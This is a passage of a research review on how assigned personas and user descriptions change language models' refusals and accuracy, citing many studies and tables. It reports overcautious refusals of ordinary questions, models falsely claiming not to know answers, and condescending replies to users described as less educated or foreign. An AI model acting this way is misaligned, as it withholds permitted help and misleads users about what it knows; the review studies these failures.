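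This is only a hint, because the regression pools all models and tasks. At least one row of its table is probably mislabeled, since it shows Llama 3.1 refusing slightly more than Llama 3, which contradicts the refusal rates. A model might also object more readily to a direct question about what a Black person would think. Counting the replies that begin with "no" would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include that count.

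The same problem affects the comparison with prompts that mention no persona. Those prompts are commands, such as "Label this text as ...", which nobody would answer with "No." Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Some of that gap may come from phrasing the persona prompts as questions instead of commands.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not check the detector against human judgment. They expected it to miss some refusals, so that the true rates would be slightly higher than reported. It probably does miss some, since the paper's main text gives "as an AI" as an example of an opening that counts, but the full list in the appendix leaves it out. However, the "No" problem inflates the reported rates, and nobody knows which error is larger.

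Keyword detection of refusals is imperfect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors with the labels human annotators agreed on. Phrase matching gave the same label for 90.0% of replies, and a trained classifier for 96.3%. An error rate near 10% matters little if a model refuses half the time, but it could hide a difference of two or three percentage points between personas.

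Annotators often disagree about partial refusals, in which a model answers some of the request and declines the rest. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators labeled 500 pairs of replies to adversarial prompts. They agreed on 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals.

Using a language model to judge the replies doesn't solve the problem either. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) used a small model as a judge and then had three people review 500 of the replies it had labeled as refusals. By majority vote, 27.2% of them contained an answer. In a typical case, the model wrote that it had no data on the question but then gave an estimate. In others, the model dropped its persona, introduced itself as an AI, and still picked a number. The errors were concentrated in a few long-winded models. For one of these,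 correcting for the errors reduced the apparent excess of refusals on sensitive questions from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9.

Luz de Araujo and Roth don't count a reply as a refusal if an answer can be extracted from it. This rule avoids much of the problem, but it would be hard to apply to an essay.

It would also help to record the reason for each refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted 16 recent models' refusals of harmful requests by stated reason, which could be a lack of capacity, a policy, an ethical objection, or none. A language model's labels matched the human ones in 72 of 77 cases. For most of the models, the main stated reason was ethical. Persona studies would need to split the capacity category, because it includes statements such as "I am an AI and have no feelings," which are unrelated to the persona's supposed abilities.

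### Whether persona effects have been overestimated

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude in a preprint that "persona effects have been overestimated" and that other factors may be responsible. Their main evidence is a ranking of causes in which the choice of model matters most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

The ranking comes from a sensitivity measure, which captures how much knowing a single factor tells us about the chance of a refusal. The importance of model choice is the average absolute difference between each model's refusal rate and the rate over all prompts. The same procedure works for task, persona and wording. The formal version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to shift to turn one distribution into another. With only two outcomes, refusal or no refusal, this distance is the absolute difference between the two rates.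 The rescaled result runs from 0, when the factor carries no information, to 1, when it determines the outcome.

By a rough calculation from the published averages, the refusal rate over all models and tasks is about 7%. The rate for a given model differs from this by 9 percentage points on average, the rate for a given task by 5, and the rate for a given persona by about 2.

Personas do rank well behind, but this result depends on which models are included. Leaving out the two Llama 2 models reduces the average effect of model choice from 9 points to under 3. Wording's low rank is also misleading because the measure averages over all models, so the rise in refusals that strict wordings caused in Llama 2 partly cancels the fall they caused in other models. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals depended almost entirely on the wording.

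The effect of mentioning a persona differed just as much between models. Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts with no persona and 87% with one, so most of its refusals had little to do with personas. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17% with a persona and none without one. Researchers who tested only Llama 2 could easily blame the persona for refusals that the task alone would have produced, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rightly warn. But an average over 16 models is little help to a developer who has already chosen one. Across all models and tasks, prompts about a Black person led to refusals 14.67% of the time, compared with 4.24% for an able-bodied person.

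The abstract of the version Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues published in November 2025 no longer includes the claim about overestimation, but it keeps the finding that personas affect refusals less as models become more capable. That finding is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a persona can't make much difference to the refusal rate of a model that never refuses.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the assistants that most people use. All 16 models are open, none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, the largest has 32 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024.

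### Sensitive words or doubts about ability

In ChatGPT-3.5, the personas that most often led to abstentions were the physically-disabled person, the religious person and the atheist, while race personas rarely did. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Black and White personas led to the most refusals, averaging 14.67% and 12.34%. Transgender women, Muslims and transgender men followed, all between 8% and 9%, and atheists were near the bottom. Compared with the atheist persona, the odds of a refusal were about 14 times as high for a Black person and 9 times as high for a White person, but only about twice as high for a physically-disabled or religious person.

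Models probably refused because a prompt that names a race and then quotes an insult resembles the racist requests that developers train them to refuse. The White persona provides the most useful evidence. No common stereotype portrays White people as unable to tell whether a text is rude, so a low opinion of the group's abilities can't explain why models refused to answer for them. The explanations that Kamruzzaman and colleagues collected for Black and White personas were objections to stereotypes about race, which also fits this account. So does the gap between "black person" and "african-american person."

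Models also refuse this kind of material when the prompt contains no persona. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language. They counted replies that refused or added unrequested moral advice, which made up between about 3% and 32% of the total, depending on the model and the collection of posts. To compare targets, they divided each group's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. For disability it was 0.99, so posts about disabled people were refused about as often as posts overall. When they translated the English posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The content was largely the same, which again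 suggests a reaction to particular words.

Refusals triggered by identity words are still unfair. Models refused more often for Black personas than for White ones, and more often for Muslim personas (8.33%) than for Christian ones (5.62%). Whatever the cause, a person who asks a model to write from a Black character's point of view is more likely to be refused than one who asks for a White character's.

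The contrast with abstentions is also weaker than it looks, because the two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts. In the third-person format, an abstention would probably read, "A physically-disabled person would be unable to classify this text." The detector would miss that sentence because it doesn't begin with any of the listed phrases. The low rate for disabled personas therefore doesn't show that these models had stopped treating disability as an inability to think.

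Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training gives better evidence about the cause. Zahraei and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 32B, an open model. Its refusal rate on sensitive survey questions rose from 9% after the first stage of instruction training to 19% after the second and 36% after the third. The answers it did give matched human survey data slightly better at the end than at the start, so the added refusals don't seem to come from a loss of knowledge. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that in two small models, the internal representation of a compliant character can keep a refusal from appearing in the reply, but the study did not test social identities.

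### Newer models and national identities

Zahraei and colleagues provide the closest thing to an update. They gave 26 models, including GPT-5, questions from two large opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 questions about subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, they compared refusal rates for three English prompt formats:

| Format | Average refusal rate |
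|---|---|
| No identity | 21.8% |
| "Imagine you are" a person of a given nationality | 24.1% |
| "How would an average" person of that nationality respond | 17.6% |

The difference between assigning a nationality and asking about an average person is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.3-point difference between the first two rows is small compared with the judge's errors, so it is weak evidence that assigning a nationality increases refusals. Neither study tested whether the third-person format also reduces refusals for race. If it does, the refusal rates in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' experiment could be lower than those an assigned persona would produce.

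GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones. The Gemma 3 models refused at most about 5% of the sensitive questions, which suggests that the rise in Gemma 2 did not continue. But Im and colleagues counted refusals or moralizing in 20% of Gemma 3 27B's replies on one of their collections of hateful posts. The model seems much more likely to refuse or moralize when asked to work with an insulting text than when asked to answer a survey as an Egyptian or a Turk.

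## Answers withheld because of who the user is said to be

A model can withhold an answer because of what it has been told about the user, even when it isn't playing a character itself. In one case from Akpinar and colleagues, a user described as a retiree who helps preserve Salvation Army records asked whether knee strength, stability and walking ability are related in Parkinson's disease. The model correctly answered yes when the description was left out, but when it was included, the model called itself an "AI assistant without medical training" and recommended asking a specialist.

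This reply is technically a false refusal rather than an abstention, because it gives the model's lack of knowledge, not the persona's, as the reason for not answering. That reason is also easier to disprove, since the same model answers the question when given no information about the user.

### Matched and unrelated users

Akpinar and colleagues drew up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), short factual questions (SimpleQA), yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA), statements to check against a Wikipedia table (TabFact), and expert-level science questions (GPQA). They kept a question only if two classifiers both judged it objective, which removed 19% of the PubMedQA questions and at most 2% of any other dataset.

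They put each question to six models in three ways: alone, after a description of someone likely to ask it, and after a description picked at random from a large public collection of invented people. For a question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the matched user was a trainee in chronobiology, the study of biological rhythms, and the unrelated user was an aspiring shipbroker. The largest effects appeared on PubMedQA:

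| Model | No persona | Matched user | Unrelated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.17% | 47.59% | 18.05% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.99% | 48.21% | 35.97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.15% | 55.01% | 44.13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 47.96% | 46.30% | 39.93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.44% | 50.80% | 45.12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.12% | 47.84% | 41.78% |

All six drops in accuracy with an unrelated user are statistically significant. Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest of the Claude models, lost more than half of its correct answers, while the other five models lost 3 to 9 percentage points. Its 18% accuracy is well below chance, so it probably often gave no usable answer.

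Claude 3 Sonnet's trivia score also fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while no other model lost much more than one point. On GPQA, no model's score changed significantly. Models struggled most with PubMedQA, probably because a medical question from someone with no medical background looks like a request for personal medical advice.

The gains with matched users fit this explanation, since a biomedical researcher who asks about a clinical finding gives the model little reason for caution. But the model under test wrote the matched descriptions, and some contain hints. For example, the description for the Aschoff question calls him a pioneer of research on biological rhythms, which the question doesn't mention.

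### What the models wrote instead of an answer

To find out why answers changed, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the model was right either with no persona or with an unrelated user, but not both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the replies using examples from one of the researchers. That researcher then used Claude to revise the categories over two rounds.

| What the model did | Cases |
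|---|---|
| Claimed not to know the answer | 868 |
| Noted that the question did not fit the user | 565 |
| Withheld the answer because of the user's presumed intent | 229 |
| Refused because the question was irrelevant to the user | 206 |
| Refused on ethical grounds because of the user's traits | 65 |
| Took on the user's identity | 35 |
| Steered toward ethical issues in the user's field | 33 |

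In one of the ethical refusals, a user described as "a skilled safecracker" asked which European country calls its parliament the Vouli (Greece). The model declined to help with "illegal activities related to safecracking" and offered to provide facts on topics that involve no crime, even though the question did not involve any.

The model mistook itself for the orthodontist who had asked about the Danube and refused to answer. Its refusal closely resembled the abstentions of the 2023 ChatGPT, but nobody had told this model to be an orthodontist.

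Akpinar and colleagues selected the 2,001 cases in the table because the model's two answers differed in correctness. The sample excludes questions that a model got right both times, so the seven counts are not rates, and the 868 cases of claimed ignorance do not mean that models claim ignorance 43% of the time. The selection rule also allows cases in which the persona turned a wrong answer into a right one.

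The categories also overlap. For example, the refusal to name the inventor of the hovercraft included both a statement that the question was unrelated to the user's swimming career and a claim to have no relevant knowledge. The cases come from all six models, which failed at different rates. By a rough calculation from the published scores, Claude 3 Sonnet accounts for a little over half of the net loss of correct answers, so the table may mostly reflect one old model's behavior.

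We can be quite sure that a model knew the answer it withheld about the hovercraft or the Danube, because it is very unlikely to produce "Christopher Cockerell" by luck. The Parkinson's case is weaker evidence, since "yes" is an easy guess. The models also ran at default settings, under which answers vary from run to run, so some of the 2,000 answers would probably have changed without any persona. A persona can also lead to a wrong answer without any refusal. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Misleads* that a user's chat history can shift factual answers toward things the user said earlier.

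### What an instruction to be objective repaired

Before the main experiment, Akpinar and colleagues tried a remedy on the Claude models, adding a system prompt that begins "You are an objective question-answering assistant" and asks for accurate, clear and concise responses.

The instruction made accuracy depend a good deal less on who the user was said to be. On SimpleQA, an unrelated user changed Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by 89% in relative terms without the instruction and by 58% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the change shrank from 22% to 0.3%. Matched users caused smaller changes even without the instruction, and most of these shrank too, such as from 4.5% to 1.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA.

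Because the instruction worked, the researchers kept it for everything else. The fall from 40% to 18% on PubMedQA and the 2,000 cases, including the safecracker and the orthodontist, therefore all occurred with the instruction in place. A product without such an instruction could do worse.

They describe the instruction as telling models to put facts ahead of the persona, but it never mentions the user. A model can follow it exactly and still decide that a swimmer should not be asking about hovercraft. In that reply, the model seems to have borrowed from the instruction, calling itself "an AI assistant focused on providing factual information" just before it withheld the fact. A sentence saying that the user's background has no bearing on the answer might work better.

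The near-perfect result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also depends on which users the test includes. Akpinar and colleagues kept the same instruction and tested three Claude models with user personas that differed in authority, reading level and willingness to believe what they read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had hardly reacted to random personas, answered 31.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly with no persona, 16.0% with a skeptical user and 14.5% with a credulous one.

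Some of that loss may be defensible. SimpleQA is hard enough that the model is usually wrong, and a user who accepts nothing without primary sources might prefer no answer to an unreliable one. That reasoning doesn't justify Claude 3 Sonnet's results on trivia, where its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 49.4% with a credulous user and to 42.0% with a conspiracy theorist. It often lectured credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering.

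Reading level had a smaller effect. On PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 40.8% of questions correctly for advanced readers and 31.0% for users at the lowest reading level. Akpinar and colleagues report that the two Sonnet models often gave the lowest-level readers wrong answers or redirected them to simpler material.

### Less educated users and non-native speakers

An earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), looked at education directly. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Each question followed a short introduction by the user. One user is Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another is Alexei, from a small village in Russia, who likes fishing and old cars and adds, "I speak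 English but not fancy, yes?"

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the prompt had no user introduction. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, less consistent for Llama 3, and not significant for GPT-4 with less educated users. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers.

Alexei and Dr. Williams differ in much more than schooling, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of introductions with the same hobbies and nearly the same language, changing only the education:

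| Model and test | No user | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
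| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

Claude scored 26 percentage points lower on basic science when the user was described as an Iranian with little education, but less than one point lower when the Iranian user was described as well educated.

The results for the other two models support the paper's title much less. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this test, although it lost two or three points on SciQ with another set of less educated users. Llama 3 lost 21 points on SciQ even for the educated American, and it did best on TruthfulQA for the less educated Iranian. With the other set of users, Llama 3 lost nothing on SciQ for educated people from the US, Iran and China, but lost 12 to 15 points for less educated ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues based the educated introductions in that set on real ones and the rest on generated text, so differences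 in the writing may explain part of the gap.

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from users described as foreign and having little education, compared with 3.61% when the prompt gave no information about the user. It refused 3.77% of questions from educated foreigners and 3.01% from less educated Americans, so neither trait alone had much effect. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often when the prompt introduced the user than when it didn't.

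In many of its refusals, Claude treated an exam question as unsuitable for the person asking. When a user described as Russian and less educated asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than a conventional one, Claude wouldn't discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. When no user was described, it answered "nuclear." In another reply, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." It also refused to answer some users' questions about anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks, but answered the same questions for others.

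Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. The figure appears to be a share of refusals, not all replies. If so, and if the same share holds for the foreign users, about one in twenty replies to them was a condescending refusal.

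Some of the examples contain the right answer. Claude told Alexei, "Bar graph is right answer," and later added "da?" This reply is plainly insulting, but it doesn't withhold the answer.

Several of the mocking replies read as if Claude were speaking as the user. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another reply it said "this ol' boy's expertise" was in car repair and whittling, the hobbies of Jimmy, a less educated Texan in the same study. The orthodontist case follows the same pattern. Claude may have been continuing in the voice of the introduction rather than mocking anyone, but a user who received the reply could hardly tell the difference.

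Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from answering people they might mislead. This would explain the remark about the small village, but the study doesn't test it. Few real users describe where they live before asking a chemistry question. The researchers also concede that a language model wrote many of the introductions and that these exaggerate, which may have inflated the effects.

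### Whether newer models still withhold answers

Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet are both from 2024. The best evidence that something similar survives in later models comes from Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, who tested models as agents that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. The benchmark pairs harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. Refusals of the harmless ones rose when the user's message opened with a few sentences about the user:

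| Model | No description | Job and hobbies | Same, plus "I have a mental health condition" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The user in the middle column is described as a project coordinator who likes reading, movies and travel. For Opus 4.5, this bland description accounts for more than half of the total rise in refusals. The sentence about mental health added 14 more refusals in 176 tasks. Yildirim cautions that its effects across the whole study are modest and don't all remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a small follow-up, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

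Yildirim suggests that a model may refuse because it treats the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and becomes more careful, or because certain keywords trigger a safety filter. Doubts about what the user can understand probably have little to do with these refusals. The tasks themselves resemble harmful ones, which helps explain why Opus 4.5 refused more than a quarter of them even when the prompt didn't describe the user.

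Adding a user profile now seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary test questions. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on math, common sense and general knowledge, and report that accuracy fell by at most 4.3%. They scored refusals and wrong answers the same way, so it's impossible to tell from this figure whether the models withheld any answers.

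Wang and colleagues also tried a more specific remedy than asking the model to be objective. They had it reason about whether it needed the profile and past conversations before answering. On a scale where 100 means no irrelevant personal references, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0. This step addresses the mistake more directly, but whether it would also stop refusals based on irrelevant personal details is an open question.

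### The same user, described in different ways

All of these users were described outright. In practice, a model may be given only a name or some earlier messages. Weeber and colleagues compared these ways of conveying a persona, using ten personas defined by gender, race or age and putting 1,666 questions to seven models. For each of 24 combinations of task and attribute, they tested whether groups received significantly different answers. Explicit statements in the user prompt led to differences in 20 combinations, human-written chat histories in 9, and names in the system prompt in only 1.

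A model can therefore treat the same user differently depending on which cue it gets about their identity. Chat histories made a difference in nine combinations, but another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of them. On some tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed when the model saw a stated race instead of a chat history.

Akpinar et al. and Poole-Dayan et al. both explicitly described the user in the user prompt, the cue that had the most effect here. Their results probably overstate the effect when a model has to infer who the user is from earlier conversation. They may be more accurate for an assistant whose memory stores sentences such as "The user is an orthodontist."

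In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, two cues for race led to significantly opposite conclusions about which group did better. A study that used only one cue would have got the direction wrong about a third of the time.

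One reason is that models often don't recognise the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when the prompt stated their race, but in under 2% when it had only a chat history. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations and found correspondingly small gaps between groups. The topics users had discussed predicted the models' advice better than their demographics did. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the two furthest apart differed by $342 on average, while individual conversations could shift the advice by up to $20,000.

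Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B to respond in one sentence to 2,219 fragments of Wikipedia text on gender, race, religion and politics, and measured how often it refused. The estimated chance of a refusal was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a White man. Refusals nearly disappeared when the request was in African American English and the user stated no race.

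Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías count as refusals, only 38 openly declined on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, which are a fairly natural response when the prompt is half a sentence. This breakdown makes their conclusion doubtful that stating an identity triggers safety filters and using dialect bypasses them.

The Black user received 630 of these evasions, and the White and Singaporean users received 848 between them. A plain request in standard English with no description received 95. Gemma was far more likely to evade when users described themselves at all, and more likely still when they said they were Black. But the descriptions also included a job and the words "I need help with this," which the plain request lacked, so the stated identity may not explain the whole increase. Qwen3-VL 8B, the other model in the study, never refused.

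## Faulty assumptions that enter the reasoning

A faulty assumption is harder to notice than a refusal, because the model still gives an answer and every step after the false one can be correct.

In a constructed example, a model is asked how long a hiker takes to walk 12 km at 4 km/h. The correct answer is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 hours. A model answering as a physically disabled person might reason that a disabled person walks at about half the normal speed, and change 4 km/h to 2 km/h. It then divides correctly and gets 12 ÷ 2 = 6 hours.

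The model inferred slow walking from the persona and turned it into a number. The question gives the speed, so it is irrelevant that some disabled people walk slowly. If the question had been "How long would it take you to walk 12 km?", with no speed given, a slower pace might have been a reasonable guess.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Models often add traits that nobody mentioned. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and asked for personalized content. In every model, 35% to 49% of the personalized claims went further than the facts supported. An independent judge tended to find more of this over-inference in models that reported less of it in their own work. But the tasks asked for personalization, which encourages guessing, so these rates don't measure how often a guess would affect the answer to a question with a correct answer.

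A model can also draw a false assumption from a true fact. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a parent who once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas is planning a child's birthday and says that budget is not a concern. A model that plans a cheap party treats one past decision as a general trait and ignores what the parent just said. *PersEvalBench* separates this error from cases where the model uses only true facts but gives one of them too much weight.

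*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a possible explanation for faulty assumptions in assistants with memory. The models it tested gave much more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length, and the memory systems retrieved memories unrelated to the question. Attention is how strongly a model weights each part of the text as it computes a reply. High attention to a memory doesn't prove that the memory changed the answer.

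### Few documented cases in calculations

Clear examples like the hiker's are hard to find in the published research. All the biased replies printed in *Bias Runs Deep* end without an answer. In one, ChatGPT-3.5 takes the persona of a religious person and rejects "the concept of uncertainty or the need for scientific measurements." That is a false assumption about religious people, but the model doesn't use it to calculate anything. Gupta and colleagues released about 1.5 million model outputs, which may well include completed calculations based on such assumptions, but their paper doesn't show one.

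The evidence for faulty reasoning without refusal is indirect. On college mathematics questions that the model attempted under both personas, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona. This comparison uses a single run on a 99-question exam, so a drop from 33 correct answers to 20 would produce it. The model also made these errors without openly stating a stereotype, so the cause can't be identified from the lower score.

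Faulty assumptions are somewhat better documented outside mathematics. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and a smaller medical model on drug-safety predictions under 25 personas, and some responses gave the persona's identity as the reason for the decision. Excluding these responses raised accuracy for many personas, although differences between personas remained. The study calls the excluded responses "identity-based deferrals," so some may have been closer to refusals than to wrong predictions.

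*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning and answer change together. The model had to classify one text as hate speech, offensive language or normal. With a highly educated persona, it focused on the attack on a protected group and leaned towards hate speech. It chose "offensive language" with a left-wing persona and with one that had no formal education, and "normal" with a right-wing persona. The researchers selected this striking case, and people disagree about such labels, so it is weaker evidence of an error than a wrong sum would be.

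### User memory and emotional reasoning

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed classification of reasoning errors. The researchers tested 15 models on short stories about other people's emotions. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose his most likely feeling. The correct answer is joy. A model that knows its user has money problems might choose relief instead, even though Kevin is not the user.

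Researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of thirty invented user profiles. In one pair, the advantaged user holds an endowed chair in history at an Ivy League university, while the disadvantaged user teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for interlibrary loans. The researchers put each profile in the system prompt as if it were the assistant's memory. They also asked human annotators whether the correct answer to each question could reasonably depend on a person's background, and removed nine of the 42 questions as a result.

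| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85% | 64.91% | 62.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91% | 80.10% | 77.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85% | 81.62% | 76.57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.55% | 75.96% | 70.81% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.73% | 74.81% | 75.58% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64% | 69.92% | 69.49% |

Some of the drop from the first column to the others may come from the extra text alone. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B fell from 63.64% to 44.04%, even though adding user profiles had raised it.

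Comparing the two kinds of user is more informative because both profiles add text. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick were each about five percentage points less accurate for disadvantaged users. Differences in the profiles' length, readability or emotional tone did not appear to explain such gaps. Qwen2.5 7B, however, was about seven points more accurate for disadvantaged users.

In a smaller follow-up, telling three models that the user had a disability, had a low income or had dropped out of high school made no significant difference to their accuracy. The full profiles combine many such details, and it's unclear which matter.

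### What the models did when they were wrong

Fang and colleagues then examined the reasoning behind wrong answers. Two language models sorted the errors into classes, and human annotators decided the cases where they disagreed. "Persona distraction" means that irrelevant details about the user influenced the reasoning. "Context fabrication" means that the model invented a circumstance found in neither the question nor the profile. If a model assumed that Kevin had been afraid of losing his job, for example, that would be context fabrication. The table gives each class as a share of wrong answers:

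| Model | Persona distraction, advantaged | Persona distraction, disadvantaged | Context fabrication, advantaged | Context fabrication, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.92% | 70.70% | 1.42% | 2.34% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.94% | 43.37% | 2.15% | 1.10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.15% | 39.53% | 14.15% | 18.27% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 39.51% | 16.26% | 16.41% | 15.92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.02% | 29.55% | 0.90% | 0.38% |
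| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.81% | 3.56% | 5.88% | 2.67% |

These figures probably overstate how often a profile caused an error. The classifiers were instructed to count any use of profile information in the reasoning as persona distraction, whether or not it affected the answer. The study also doesn't report how often models used the profile when they answered correctly. If DeepSeek-R1 also used it in 93% of its correct answers, the 93% in the table would be weak evidence that the profile caused its mistakes.

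Comparing models gives only mixed support for the idea that profile details cause errors. GPT-OSS 20B fits the idea, since it almost never used the profile and lost no accuracy. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost more accuracy than DeepSeek-R1, even though it used the profile in far fewer of its wrong answers. Most of Claude's errors fit none of the classes.

The paper's tables and text also disagree about how errors differ between users. In the tables, persona distraction is more common for advantaged users in five of the six models, but the text describes the errors for these users as more varied and less dominated by persona distraction. The percentages for DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with 353 errors for advantaged users and 256 for disadvantaged users, although the model was less accurate for disadvantaged users. The labels of the two tables may be swapped, but the paper also reports that errors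 for disadvantaged users often involved confusing important and trivial information, which fits the printed labels in four of the six models. It is safer to conclude only that several models often brought the user into questions about somebody else.

Training may reduce the problem. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 500 pairs of answers to make the models prefer a correct answer that ignored the profile over a wrong one. In Gemma 2 2B, a 5.5-point gap in favor of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap against them. Both models also became slightly worse at following instructions.

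### Conclusions that suit the persona

A persona can give a model a preferred conclusion as well as a trait. People often judge evidence less critically when it supports their side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assigned personas produce the same effect in models. The study gave eight models eight personas, based on four political and social attributes, and two tasks from studies of people.

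In the first task, the models had to tell true news headlines from false ones. They were up to 9% worse at this with a persona than without one.

In the second, the models interpreted numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control. As an invented example, suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned handguns and in 90 of 120 cities that did not. Crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, but at a higher rate in the cities without one (75% against 67%). A persona that supports gun control might compare only the counts, while one that opposes it has a reason to go on and calculate the rates.

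Dash and colleagues found that political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret gun control evidence correctly when the correct conclusion suited their politics. A rise from 40% to 76% correct, for example, would be an increase of that size. The 90% figure is a maximum, so the typical effect was smaller. An average score could hide the effect completely, because gains on evidence that suits a persona's politics may be cancelled out by losses on the rest.

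These results could come from a faulty premise, such as "gun bans work, so the table must show it." They could also come from the model deliberately imitating a partisan, which is arguably what the prompt asked for. A researcher simulating voters might want that imitation, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the table read correctly. Prompts intended to reduce the bias were largely ineffective.

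Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with base language models and found that the models did not behave as people were expected to. The two findings are compatible if the assigned persona supplies the motive, but the experiments also differ in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove this.

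### Questions that leave room for a premise

Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no difference between personas on MMLU, but clear differences when the same four models gave salary advice. In the salary prompts, a user applying for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver asked what salary to request. In some versions, the user also stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status, as in "I am a Hispanic person."

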